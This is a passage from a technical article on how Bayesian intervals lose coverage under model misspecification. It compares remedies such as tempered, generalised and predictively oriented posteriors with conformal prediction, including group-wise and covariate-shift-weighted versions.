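| Truth excluded by the prior | Prior allows means from 0 to 1, true mean is 3; standard deviation fixed at its true value, 1 | 36% |

Unequal noise and a wrong curve both leave average coverage almost unchanged. To see this for a wrong curve, suppose a straight line is fitted to outcomes equal to $x^2$ plus noise with standard deviation 0.3, for inputs spread evenly between $-1$ and 1. The best line is flat, at a height of 1/3, and the fitted variance includes the curvature as well as the noise. The intervals are then too wide around $x=0.6$, where the line crosses the parabola, and too narrow at the edges. At $x=2$, outside the data, the interval is still centred on 1/3 but the outcomes are centred on 4, so coverage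 is practically zero.

Both errors are common in Bayesian optimisation, which uses a probability model to choose the next experiment. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (Stanton, Maddox and Wilson, 2023) describes the standard model, a Gaussian process, which is a prior over whole functions. Its usual versions assume equal noise everywhere and a function smooth enough to have a slope at every point, so they can fit sudden jumps poorly. In the paper's illustration with 27 noisy observations, 81% credible intervals had noticeably worse coverage than conformal ones in regions with little training data. The paper still defends simple assumptions, because a smooth model can learn faster and a normal noise distribution saves much computation.

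A model with tails that are too light can produce intervals that are too wide or too narrow, depending on the stated level. The Student's t distribution in the table produces occasional extreme values, which inflate the fitted variance and make the 90% interval too wide. The 99% interval is too narrow. It covers 97.9%, so it misses about twice as often as it should. The relative error grows further into the tails, which matters for forecasts of rare events. Jewson attributes the influence of extreme values to the logarithm in the likelihood, because the penalty for an observation grows without limit as the model's density there approaches zero. A single outlier can therefore move the whole fit, and the traditional Bayesian response is to use a heavier-tailed model.

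The effect of ignoring dependence depends on what the cases share. In the table's example, each instrument has its own constant error with a standard deviation of 1, and readings scatter around it with the same standard deviation. An analyst with data from one instrument can observe only the scatter. A reading from a new instrument differs from the old average by the scatter plus the errors of both instruments, so the difference has a variance of 3 instead of 1. Conformal prediction would fail here too, because a reading from a new instrument is not exchangeable with the others.

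In a long time series, a model that ignores dependence can still have the right coverage overall, as with the forecaster who gave rain a 50% chance every day. But if successive days have a correlation of 0.8, a 90% interval based on the overall spread covers 99% of the days that follow an average day and only 77% of those that follow a day 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

A prior does permanent damage only if it rules out the true value. If the prior is uniform from 0 to 1 and the true mean is 3, the posterior concentrates near 1 however much data is collected. If the model also estimated the variance, the estimate would grow to account for the error, and the interval would cover about 95% of outcomes but be more than twice as wide as necessary. A normal prior centred on the wrong value gives every mean some density, so enough data will correct it, though this can take far more data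 than the analyst has.

### Wrong priors in an early comparison with conformal regions

Melluish, Saunders and colleagues (2001), in *Comparing the Bayes and typicalness frameworks*, tested both Bayesian and conformal regions ("typicalness" was their term for conformal prediction). Their first data set had five inputs, each drawn uniformly between $-10$ and 10. The outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise with variance 1, and the weights came from a standard normal distribution. Both methods used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that pulls the weights towards zero with a strength $a$. In Bayesian terms, the prior gives each weight mean zero and variance $1/a$. So $a=1$ is the correct prior, and $a=10{,}000$ assumes the weights are around 0.01 in size. Each experiment used 100 training and 100 test cases and was repeated ten times.

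With the correct prior, the Bayesian regions contained the outcomes at their stated rates, and the conformal regions did about as well. With $a=10{,}000$, only about 15% of outcomes fell inside the 90% Bayesian regions. The conformal regions had almost exactly their stated coverage at every value of $a$.

A short calculation explains the 15%. The squares of one input add up to about 3,300 over 100 training cases, so the estimated weights are about $3{,}300/(3{,}300+10{,}000)$, or a quarter, of their true size, and the predictions typically miss by roughly 10. But the Bayesian formula for the predictive variance depends only on the inputs, $a$ and the assumed noise. It gives a variance of 1.01, so the 90% region is still about 3.3 wide, as it was with the correct prior. A region with real 90% coverage has to be around 30 wide, so the conformal method keeps its coverage by returning regions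 too wide to be very informative about the outcome.

On real data, the Bayesian regions were too narrow for car fuel consumption and too wide for Boston house prices, while the conformal regions were valid for both. A Bayesian classifier had valid error rates under the correct prior, but made too many errors under an incorrect prior and on a data set of heart patients.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Bayesian methods. Melluish and colleagues, including Vovk, a co-inventor of conformal prediction, fixed the noise variance of their Bayesian regression at 1, which few Bayesians would do with real data. A fixed variance can by itself make regions too narrow on one data set and too wide on another. The experiment with the wrong prior is more convincing, though a prior variance that is wrong by a factor of 10,000 is extreme.

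### When the posterior does not settle on the best model

All the calculations above assume that the posterior reaches the closest distribution in the model. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017), the shorter published version of the 2014 report, describes ordinary linear regressions in which the posterior fails to reach it across a wide range of sample sizes.

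In the simulations, the outcome is the sum of four inputs, each multiplied by 0.1, plus normal noise. The analyst does not know which inputs matter, and averages over 51 regressions that use the first 0, 1, 2, ..., 50 inputs. The priors are standard, and each regression has a single noise variance for all cases. In the control condition, this model is correct and the noise variance is 1/40. In the other condition, each case has a 50% chance of being "easy", which means that all its inputs and its outcome are exactly zero. The remaining cases have noise with variance 1/20.

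The average noise variance is still 1/40, and the closest distribution in the model is still the regression with the right four inputs and coefficients. The easy cases lie exactly on that regression, so they look harmless.

Averaged over 30 runs, Bayesian inference did very well in the control condition. With the easy cases added, the posterior moved to regressions with far too many inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen's longer report puts the squared error at around three times that of the best regression up to about 100 observations. The predictions were also overconfident, because the actual squared error was larger than the predictive distribution implied. Bayesian inference recovered only with much more data, and recovery took even longer with 100 candidate inputs, although the additional inputs made no difference in the control condition.

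The problem comes from mixing regressions that have many inputs and different coefficients. These regressions nearly agree when all the inputs are zero and disagree elsewhere, so their mixture has a small variance at zero and a large variance elsewhere. The real noise has the same pattern, which no single regression in the model can reproduce. The mixture therefore has a better logarithmic score than the best single regression, and Bayesian updating is based on that score. Yet the regressions in the mixture have poor coefficients, and their average predicts poorly too. Grünwald and van Ommen call this "hypercompression". It can occur only when mixtures of the model's distributions lie outside the model, as they do here, since a mixture of two normal distributions can have two peaks.

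This does not contradict the convergence theorems, which need stronger conditions when the model is wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen believe that with infinitely many candidate inputs the posterior would never recover, but their simulations only suggest this. For a more artificial classification problem, Grünwald and Langford (2007) prove in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* that the error of the Bayesian classifier can stay above the best achievable error no matter how much data there is.

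It is much less clear how often this happens in practice. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their example "evilly", and the effect is smaller if the easy cases vary a little around zero. One widely recommended prior avoided the problem when half the cases were easy, but not when the share was somewhat higher. Cross-validation and two standard model selection criteria also had severe problems on these data, so the difficulty is not limited to Bayesian methods. Grünwald and van Ommen do cite preliminary work by Rianne de Heide, who found similar overfitting in daily temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution measurements from London. Giving the likelihood less weight in the update helped considerably in both the simulations and de Heide's data.

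### What posterior predictive checks detect

Analysts can look for such errors with a posterior predictive check. They draw a parameter value from the posterior, simulate a data set of the same size as the real one, and compute a summary of it, such as its variance or largest value. They repeat this many times and compare the real summary with the simulated ones. If the real value is far outside the simulated range, the model does not reproduce that feature of the data.

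Czuber's nineteen counts have a sample variance of 10.9. Data sets simulated from the variance-1 model have sample variances around 1, and almost none would come near 10.9, so the check readily identifies this model as bad. In the model with variance 14, about 73% of simulated data sets have a larger sample variance than the real one, which is no cause for concern.

The posterior predictive check would have missed the error if the analyst had chosen the mean as the summary. The variance-1 model reproduces the mean of the counts almost perfectly, because the posterior for $\theta$ centres on it. In general, a check has little power to detect misfit in features that the parameters have adapted to, because it tests the model on the data used to fit it. If the noise varied with the input, the overall variance would look fine, and the analyst would have to compare the variance at different inputs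 to find the problem. In Grünwald and van Ommen's simulations, counting exact zeros would reveal the easy cases, because half the outcomes are zero and a normal model would essentially never produce one.

Their results also suggest a check on the whole predictive record. If the model and prior are right, the Bayesian mixture has a probability of at most $e^{-K}$ of beating a parameter value drawn from the prior by $K$ units in total logarithmic score. In one run, the mixture led the best regression by more than 30 units after about 90 observations, which would have a probability below one in ten trillion if the model and prior were right. Outside a simulation, however, the analyst does not know which regression is best.

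Checking the model on fresh outcomes avoids using the data twice, but it takes a fair number of them. Suppose that 90% intervals really cover 80% of the time, and the analyst rejects the model if at least that many misses would have a probability below 5% under 90% coverage. With 20 new outcomes, this test detects the fault 37% of the time. With 200, it does so almost 99% of the time. With large samples, the analyst will also detect faults too small to matter, such as the normal model's fractional counts.

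No check can test the model where there are no data. The straight line fitted to a parabola might pass a test of overall coverage between $-1$ and 1 and still fail completely at $x=2$. Stanton and colleagues raise this problem for Bayesian optimisation, which searches for inputs that do better than any in the training data. A random held-out sample of the old cases is then a poor guide to accuracy on the new ones.

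## Changing the Bayesian update to cope with a wrong model

Replacing a faulty model is usually best if a better one is available. Often there isn't one, or the better model is too slow or too hard to interpret. The analyst can then keep the faulty model and change the rule that turns data into a posterior. Several such rules make Bayesian intervals less overconfident, but none has a finite-sample coverage guarantee like the one conformal prediction has.

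The rules are easiest to compare through the optimisation that Bayes' rule solves. Multiplied by $n$, the earlier formula says that the posterior $Q$ minimises the expected log loss plus the divergence from the prior:

$$\int\Big[\sum_{i=1}^n-\log p_\theta(y_i)\Big]\,dQ(\theta)\;+\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\text{prior}).$$

Jewson presents this as a reason to use the posterior even when nobody believes the model, provided one accepts these measures of fit and of closeness to the prior. The choice of divergence also makes the update coherent, meaning that updating on two batches of data in turn gives the same posterior as updating on both at once. Most of the repairs change the first term.

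### Giving the likelihood less weight

A tempered posterior multiplies the log loss by a learning rate $w$, which amounts to raising the likelihood to the power $w$:

$$p_w(\theta\mid y)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)^w.$$

With $w=1$ this is ordinary Bayes. With $w<1$ the posterior is more spread out, roughly as if the sample had only $wn$ observations.

In the earlier example, the model fixes the standard deviation of the noise at 1 when it is really 2. With a flat prior, the posterior variance of the mean is $1/n$ but should be $4/n$. Setting $w=1/4$ corrects this exactly, and the coverage of the 90% interval for the mean rises from 59% to 90%. The interval for the next outcome hardly changes, because the predictive variance only goes from $1+1/n$ to $1+4/n$. With 100 observations, that interval's coverage rises from 59% to 60%.

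McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove that this problem is general. The posterior concentrates around the best-fitting parameter whatever the value of $w$, so tempering cannot restore the coverage of predictions from a wrong model in moderate or large samples. Tempering can help in small samples, as it did in Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions with the easy cases.

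One remedy, proposed by Wu and Martin, is to also raise the model's density for the next outcome to the power $w$. For a normal density, rescaled to integrate to one, this divides the variance by $w$. In the example, the predictive variance becomes the correct $4+4/n$, and the coverage is 90%. The remedy works so well here because the model's only error is in its overall scale. One value of $w$ could not fix the straight line fitted to a parabola, whose intervals were too narrow at the edges and too wide elsewhere.

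In practice the data have to determine $w$. SafeBayes, Grünwald and van Ommen's method, predicts each observation from the earlier ones and picks the $w$ with the smallest total log loss. It averages the losses of individual parameter values instead of scoring their averaged prediction. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, derives a formula for $w$ that brings the posterior variance close to the sandwich covariance. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) uses a bootstrap to look for the $w$ at which credible sets contain the best-fitting parameter at the stated rate. The last two methods aim to cover the parameter rather than the next outcome, and both rely on large-sample approximations.

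A single learning rate $w$ may not suit every parameter. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) tested one calibrated rate in simulations of a misspecified model for linked counts, with 500 observations. The 95% intervals had coverage of 94% and 95% for two parameters but 89% for a third. Zafar and Nicholls proposed choosing $w$ with a posterior predictive check, but *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that in Gaussian models such a check can fail to identify $w$ at all.

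### Other loss functions and bagging

Generalised Bayes replaces the log loss $-\log p_\theta(y)$ with another loss, usually because the log loss is sensitive to outliers. A loss that grows more slowly, or levels off, reduces this sensitivity.

The drawback is that the width of the posterior becomes arbitrary. Jewson points out that multiplying a loss by a constant changes the uncertainty around the best parameter value but not the value itself. Doubling the loss, for instance, halves the posterior variance in large samples. Generalised posteriors therefore also need a learning rate, which the same methods supply. These posteriors also usually concentrate on a single parameter value, so in the noise example the interval for the next outcome would still have about 59% coverage with any reasonable loss. If the loss does not come from a probability model, there is no posterior predictive distribution.

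Bagging keeps the same loss but varies the data. The analyst draws $n$ cases from the data with replacement, computes the posterior, repeats this many times and averages the posteriors. Huggins and Miller call the result BayesBag. Its spread includes the variation of the estimate from sample to sample. In the noise example, this adds about $4/n$ to the model's posterior variance of $1/n$. The 90% interval for the mean then has about 93% coverage in large samples, so it is slightly wider than it needs to be. The 90% interval for the next outcome still has only 59% coverage, because the added variance shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

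### Scoring the averaged prediction

The predictively oriented posterior, which McLatchie and colleagues introduced in 2025, is aimed at the prediction itself. It minimises

$$-\frac{\lambda_n}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\log\int p_\theta(y_i)\,dQ(\theta)\;+\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\text{prior}).$$

The integral is now inside the logarithm, so this objective scores the average prediction instead of averaging the scores of individual parameter values, as ordinary Bayes does. The weight $\lambda_n$ is a learning rate. Setting it to $n$ gives the data the same weight as in ordinary Bayes, but the theory uses about $\sqrt n$. Other scoring rules can replace the logarithm.

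The order of averaging and scoring matters in the earlier example, where half the outcomes cluster around $-3$ and half around 3, and the model is a single normal distribution with variance 1. If $Q$ puts all its weight on $\theta=0$, the log loss per observation is about 5.9 under either objective. If $Q$ puts half its weight on $-3$ and half on 3, the average log loss of the two predictions is 10.4, but the log loss of their average is 2.1. As data accumulate, ordinary Bayes therefore concentrates on $\theta=0$, between the clusters, while the predictively oriented posterior keeps weight on both $-3$ and 3.

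It can also repair the noise example. Mixing normal distributions with variance 1 over normally distributed means with variance 3 gives a normal distribution with variance 4. With a broad normal prior and enough data, the interval for the next outcome should then approach 90% coverage. The posterior for $\theta$ would keep a standard deviation of about 1.7, so it would no longer describe uncertainty about the mean. Mixing cannot repair the reverse error, where the analyst fixes the standard deviation at 2 and it is really 1. No mixture is narrower than its components, so the 90% interval still covers 99.9% of outcomes.

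McLatchie and colleagues prove that, for independent data and under regularity conditions, the predictive distribution approaches the best available mixture. If that mixture predicts better than any single parameter value, the new posterior predicts better on average than the ordinary one once the sample is large enough. If the model is correct, the loss from using the new posterior is small and shrinks as $n$ grows.

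Their coverage theorem is narrower. With the logarithmic score, average coverage converges to the stated level as the sample grows if some mixture of the model's distributions matches the real source exactly. Without such a mixture, coverage will generally be wrong even in the limit.

The predictively oriented posterior also gives up coherence, since there is no simple way to update it with one more observation. It optimises the logarithmic score of a mixture, which is the quantity behind the hypercompression in Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions. SafeBayes avoids this by scoring parameter values separately, so the two remedies take opposite approaches. The predictively oriented posterior makes more sense when the aim is to predict the whole distribution of the next outcome, and SafeBayes when the aim is to find a good single regression.

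### Experiments with predictively oriented posteriors

McLatchie and colleagues' largest test was to predict redshift, the stretching of an object's light, from brightness and colours in a dataset of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars. Redshifts have a long upper tail that the 21-parameter regression could not reproduce. In cross-validation, the ordinary posterior's intervals were too narrow at levels above 90%, and the new posterior's coverage was much closer to the stated level. In a smaller example, with 5,988 golf putts, the ordinary posterior concentrated on one curve relating distance to success. The new posterior had two peaks, which may mean that the data mix two groups of golfers.

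The posterior was hard to compute because it has no explicit formula and the first algorithm needed careful tuning. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, approximate it with $m$ parameter values whose equally weighted mixture is fitted to the data, so standard sampling software can be used. This adds an error of order $1/m$ to their bound on predictive accuracy, but the bound does not concern coverage. For crime counts in 85 French regions in the 1830s, 16 parameter values were enough to predict left-out regions significantly better than ordinary Bayes. With 256 values, a sampler that updates them in parallel cut the running time from about four hours to two minutes.

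The same paper describes a case where changing the loss function did not help. Physicists fired neutrons at calcium and measured the angles at which they scattered. The standard simplified model of the nucleus cannot fit all these measurements at any parameter value. The ordinary posterior's 68% interval covered only half of the observations. A generalised posterior with an outlier-resistant loss was also overconfident, because the misfit was systematic, not caused by a few outliers. The predictively oriented posterior gave wider, more realistic predictions and a range for the softness of the nucleus's edge that closely matched the physics literature.

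*Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock, 2026) extends the method to Gaussian processes. The objective is now optimized over distributions on whole functions, but its data term depends only on a function's values at the $n$ observed inputs, so the problem reduces to finding a distribution over those $n$ values. On traffic flow data from San Jose, with 200 training sensors, the log loss on held-out sensors was 1.13 for the ordinary Gaussian process and 1.00 for the new method. With 275 training sensors, the losses were 1.11 and 0.89. The new method therefore gave a typical held-out reading a density 14% higher in the first case and 25% higher in the second. The gap widened because the ordinary process hardly improved with more sensors, as one would expect from a posterior settling on a single wrong function.

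On 16 standard regression data sets, the new process had a lower log loss than the ordinary one on 14 and roughly matched it on the other two. These gains are not guaranteed, and a lower log loss does not by itself show that intervals have the right coverage. Some of the improvement may also come from tuning, because the new process chose its noise variance on held-out data and the ordinary one did not. The new process has to use held-out data because the variance would otherwise shrink to zero.

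### Posteriors built from a predictive rule

Predictive Bayesian inference does without a likelihood and a prior. The analyst chooses a rule for predicting the next observation from the past ones, simulates an observation, adds it to the data and repeats this until the simulated population is large. The quantity of interest, such as the population mean, can then be read off. Many such simulations give a posterior for it. (Martingale posteriors are one version of this idea.)

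Frazier and Wang (2026), in *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, show that the rule determines both the centre and the width of this posterior. For a mean that the rule gets right, the large-sample coverage of a 90% interval is

$$P\left(|Z|\le1.645\sqrt{V_{\text{rule}}/V_{\text{real}}}\right),$$

where the two $V$s are the variances of outcomes under the rule and in reality. If these are 1 and 4, coverage is 59%, just as it was with the misspecified likelihood. In simulations with too small a variance, 95% intervals for the mean covered it about 70% to 75% of the time. With too large a variance, they always did.

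Quantiles are harder. The next table gives the coverage of 95% intervals for the 95th percentile of the source. The normal rule draws each new observation from a normal distribution with the current mean and variance. Fong and Yiu designed the quantile rule specifically for quantiles.

| Real data | Rule | 100 observations | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 92.0% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
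| Normal | Quantile | 26.5% | 12.0% | 2.5% |
| Gamma (skewed) | Normal | 50.5% | 36.0% | 10.0% |
| Gamma (skewed) | Quantile | 5.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The normal rule can match the mean and variance of the gamma data, so its intervals for the mean had about the right coverage. But it gets the 95th percentile wrong, and more data only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Frazier and Wang recommend simulating data from the rule and comparing their summaries with those of the real data. Comparing skewness detected the mismatch in at least 99% of the gamma data sets, while comparing variance never detected it.

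All these figures measure coverage of a fixed population quantity, not of the next outcome. That coverage holds only asymptotically, and in general it requires a rule that converges to the true data distribution. Frazier and Wang suspect, but have not proved, that bagging would make the intervals at least conservative when the rule is wrong.

### Tuning a Bayesian bootstrap for coverage

Gibson (2025), in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap*, tunes the width of the intervals directly. The Bayesian bootstrap gives the observed cases random weights that sum to one, refits the model under each set of weights, and measures uncertainty by the spread of the resulting predictions. Raising a concentration parameter makes the weights more equal, which brings the predictions closer together and narrows the intervals. Gibson chooses the parameter value with the best coverage or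 log score on held-out cases, and saves time by replacing each refit with a linear estimate of how the model's parameters would change.

The evidence for this method is mixed. On ten test functions, its 90% intervals averaged 86% coverage, ranging from 70% to 97.5%. Gibson writes that a competing Bayesian neural network had coverage of around 55%, but its average in the results table is also 86%. The bootstrap had a better average log score. On California house prices, the bootstrap's 95% intervals covered 89.1%, against 94.7% for Monte Carlo dropout, a simpler method that randomly switches off parts of a neural network at prediction time.

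Despite the paper's title, Gibson reports only observed coverage and leaves finite-sample guarantees to future work. Tuning on held-out cases resembles setting a conformal threshold, but the rank argument does not apply to a concentration parameter chosen because it worked best on those cases. An analyst who wants the guarantee can still apply a conformal correction to the tuned intervals, using a fresh calibration set.

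## What coverage on average over inputs leaves out

A conformal correction with a fresh calibration set guarantees coverage only on average over inputs (marginal coverage), so a method can reach its 90% target and still miss half the time for a tenth of the population. Bayesian intervals from a wrong model can fail in the same way, as those from the straight line fitted to a parabola did at the edges.

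### One population with two noise levels

Suppose 90% of cases belong to group A, whose outcomes scatter around their predictions with a standard deviation of 1, and 10% belong to group B, with a standard deviation of 3. The noise is normal, the predictions are centred correctly, and every record includes the group, but the analyst assumes the same standard deviation for both groups.

The Bayesian model estimates a single variance, which approaches $0.9\times1+0.1\times9=1.8$ as data accumulate. The 90% interval is then the prediction plus or minus $1.645\sqrt{1.8}=2.21$. Split conformal prediction with the absolute-error score also treats everyone alike. Its threshold approaches the $q$ that solves

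$$0.9\,P(|Z|\le q)+0.1\,P(|Z|\le q/3)=0.9,$$

where $Z$ is standard normal, so $q=1.93$. (With a finite calibration set, the threshold also varies from one set to the next.)

| Method | Half-width, A / B | Coverage in A | Coverage in B | Overall | Overall if B becomes half of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, equal noise | 2.21 / 2.21 | 97% | 54% | 93% | 76% |
| Split conformal, absolute error | 1.93 / 1.93 | 95% | 48% | 90% | 71% |
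| Separate variance or threshold for each group | 1.64 / 4.93 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The conformal intervals have exactly the right overall coverage, yet they cover group B less often than the misspecified Bayesian intervals do. The normal model makes its intervals a little too wide on average, which slightly raises coverage in B, and the conformal threshold removes the extra width. More than half of the conformal misses fall in B, which contains only 10% of the cases.

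Either method can fix this. The Bayesian can give each group its own variance, and the conformal analyst can give each group its own threshold. The intervals then have an average width of 3.95, only 2% more than the 3.86 with a single threshold, because the narrower intervals for A offset most of the extra width for B.

The fix works because the analyst knows which input matters and has many cases from each group. With dozens of inputs, some of them continuous, nobody can check every combination of input values. A method that guaranteed 90% coverage at every combination, whatever distribution the data came from, would be better.

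### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) showed that no useful method can guarantee coverage at every input for all data distributions when inputs are continuous, meaning that no single input value has positive probability. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, restate the result for numerical outcomes, where any method with such a guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input.

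The proof in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues starts with any data source $P$, any input $x_0$ and any outcome $y_0$, however implausible. A second source $P'$ draws from $P$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise returns the pair $(x_0,y_0)$. Under $P'$, the input $x_0$ practically never occurs except as part of this added pair, so whenever it occurs the outcome is $y_0$. A method with 90% coverage at every input, for every source, must therefore include $y_0$ in its set at $x_0$ at least 90% of the time when its training data come from $P'$.

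But $n$ training cases from $P'$ will contain no spike at all with probability at least $1-n\varepsilon$, and then they look just like cases from $P$. So the method must also include $y_0$ when the data really come from $P$:

$$P\big(y_0\in C(x_0)\big)\ \ge\ 0.9-n\varepsilon .$$

With 1,000 training cases and a spike of one in a million, the right-hand side is 89.9%. We can make $\varepsilon$ as small as we like, so the bound rises to 90% for every outcome $y_0$. A method that ignored the data and returned the whole number line 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise would do as well.

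The theorem applies however smooth $P$ is, so such a method cannot reserve wide intervals for strange data sources. It must give them for smooth sources too, because it has to allow for the possibility of a spike.

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives the same result from classical testing theory and extends it to outcomes with a limited range. The sets at any such input must then average at least 90% of the range in size. That means at least 90 points for an exam mark between 0 and 100, and at least 900 labels for a classifier with 1,000 labels.

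The theorem applies to Bayesian intervals as well as conformal sets, yet a correct model does give coverage at every input. Tibshirani and colleagues use the example of linear regression with normal noise of constant variance. The textbook 90% prediction interval, which a Bayesian with the usual flat prior also obtains, has exactly 90% coverage at each value of the inputs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the guarantee covers only data sources that fit the model. The straight-line assumption rules out the spike at $x_0$, and if the true relationship is a parabola, the guarantee no longer holds.

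Barber and colleagues also considered whether a method could meet the weaker goal of guaranteeing coverage in every group, such as patients under 25, that makes up a share $\delta$ or more of the population, without needing a list of the groups beforehand.

A crude way to ensure coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ in every group that makes up a fraction $\delta$ of the population is to raise the marginal target from $1-\alpha$ to $1-\alpha\delta$. At most $\alpha\delta$ of all cases are then misses, so even if they all fall in one such group, its miss rate is at most $\alpha$. For 95% coverage in every tenth of the population, the marginal target becomes 99.5%. In the two-group example, 90% coverage in B would require 99% coverage overall and an interval of $\pm4.93$ for everyone, 2.5 times as wide as the average interval with separate thresholds.

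Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do substantially better than this crude one. When inputs are continuous, every case has its own input value, so some group of inputs will contain exactly the cases whose outcomes were extreme. A method that covers every group must cover those outcomes too.

Marginal coverage limits how many inputs can have low coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) uses Markov's inequality to show that if marginal coverage is at least $1-\alpha$, coverage is at least $1-\alpha/\delta$ on at least a share $1-\delta$ of inputs. With 90% marginal coverage, at least 80% of inputs have coverage of 50% or more, and at least half have 80% or more. The bound guarantees nothing for a tenth of inputs, so a method with 90% marginal coverage may never cover group B.

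The bound improves if the analyst knows how much coverage varies between inputs. In the two-group example, the conformal coverage has a variance of about 0.02 across cases. With that variance, Colombo's second bound gives coverage of at least 48% for at least 90% of cases, and 48% is exactly the coverage in group B.

Estimating this variance from data is harder. Colombo estimated the coverage near each input from its nearest neighbours, and found variances of 0.007 to 0.015 on four data sets with a 95% target. But the number of neighbours was only the logarithm of the sample size. With five neighbours, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.0095 even if coverage were 95% everywhere, so these figures provide little information about real differences in coverage.

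### Separate thresholds for groups and classes

The impossibility proof relies on inputs that the training data never contain, so it doesn't rule out coverage within groups that appear many times in the calibration set. Mondrian conformal prediction achieves this coverage. The analyst divides the inputs into groups before looking at the calibration data, computes a threshold from each group's scores, and applies that threshold to new cases in the group. If all the cases are exchangeable, the cases within each group are too, so the rank argument works inside each group.

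Calibrating each group separately takes more data, because a finite 90% threshold for the absolute-error score requires at least nine calibration cases in every group, rather than nine overall. Out of 500 calibration cases, about 50 would come from group B, which is enough. If the analyst split the same 500 cases into 100 equal groups, each would have five, and every interval would be the whole number line. A Bayesian hierarchical model can use data from larger groups to inform predictions for small ones, but this requires an assumption about how similar the groups are.

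The groups can also depend on the outcome. If a disease affects 1% of patients, a classifier that always returns the set "healthy" has 99% marginal coverage but misses every sick patient. Class-wise conformal prediction prevents this by using a separate threshold for each label. It decides whether to include "sick" in a new patient's set by comparing the patient's score for that label with the scores of the sick patients in the calibration set. At a 90% target, at least 90% of sick patients will have "sick" in their sets. If the calibration set has fewer than nine sick patients, every set includes "sick", which is safe but uninformative.

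Both versions protect only groups that somebody has defined using recorded information. Suppose nobody had recorded whether a case belongs to A or B, and nobody could infer it from the other inputs. The interval of $\pm1.93$ would then have the correct coverage at every recorded input, but it would still cover only 48% of cases in group B.

### When the mix of inputs changes

If group B grows from a tenth to half of the cases, coverage falls to 76% for the equal-noise Bayesian interval and 71% for the conformal one. This change in the mix of groups is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes given the inputs stays the same.

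If the conformal analyst recalibrates on the new population, the threshold doubles from 1.93 to 3.85. A person in group A then gets an interval twice as wide because the population includes more people from group B, even though their own outcome is as predictable as before.

Datta and colleagues prove that split conformal prediction can produce different sets at the same input for two data sources with the same distribution of outcomes given inputs. In their proof, the outcome is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $1+x$, for inputs $x$ between 0 and 1. One source draws the inputs uniformly, and the other draws them from a Beta(2, 5) distribution, which favours small values. The score is the absolute value of the outcome. With plenty of data, the 90% threshold is about 2.51 for the uniform source and 2.13 for the Beta source. The correct half-width rises from 1.64 at $x=0$ to 3.29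 at $x=1$, so neither threshold gives 90% coverage at every input.

Datta and colleagues contrast this with Bayesian prediction, which does not depend on the distribution of inputs if the model for outcomes given inputs is correct. In the two-group example, the equal-noise Bayesian model is wrong, and refitting it to the new population widens its interval from $\pm2.21$ to $\pm3.68$, so its width depends on the mix of inputs much as the conformal threshold does. Conformal prediction with a separate threshold for each group converges to the same two thresholds whatever the mix. The dependence comes from pooling cases with different amounts of noise, which either method can do.

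In practice, the worry is that a model will be calibrated in one setting and used in another, such as a new market or a different set of sensors. Datta and colleagues advise passing a full predictive distribution from one stage of a system to the next and adding a conformal set only at the end. This is good advice if the predictive distribution is roughly right, but passing on a wrong distribution also passes on its errors.

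### Repairing a known shift with weights

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a repair for cases where the analyst knows how the inputs have changed. Let $r(x)$ be the density of input $x$ in the new population divided by its density in the calibration population. Each calibration case, and the new case, gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{r(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1}r(X_j)}.$$

The threshold is now a weighted quantile, the smallest score for which the calibration cases at or below it have at least $1-\alpha$ of the total weight. The total includes the new case's weight, which is treated as if its score were infinite. This corresponds to the $+1$ in the ordinary method.

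Suppose we see all $n+1$ cases without knowing which is the new one. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one, but under covariate shift, case $i$ is the new one with probability $w_i$, because inputs that are common in the new population are more likely to have come from it. The new score is therefore a draw from the weighted list of scores, so it falls at or below the weighted quantile with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

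When B grows from 10% to 50% of cases, each A case has $r=0.5/0.9=0.56$ and each B case has $r=0.5/0.1=5$. With ample data, the weighted threshold is 3.85, the same as after recalibration, and overall coverage returns to 90%. That 90% is an average of nearly 100% coverage in A and 80% in B.

Large weights also increase the amount of calibration data needed. With a calibration set of 18 A cases and two B cases, a new case from B carries a fifth of the total weight. The calibration cases carry the other 80%, which is less than the 90% required, so the interval is infinite.

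The guarantee requires the true weights, but the analyst usually has to estimate them, for instance from unlabelled inputs from both populations. Errors in these estimates can reduce the coverage. Weighting also cannot help with inputs that never occurred in the calibration population, such as $x=2$ when the straight line was fitted between $-1$ and 1.

A similar method handles label shift, in which the frequency of each label changes but the distribution of inputs for each label does not, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. The weights depend on the label, so they must be recomputed for each candidate label. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that class-wise coverage already protects against every label shift, just as coverage at every input would protect against every covariate shift. Weighting corrects for one known shift, which is easier and often allows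 smaller sets.

### Covering many shifts at once

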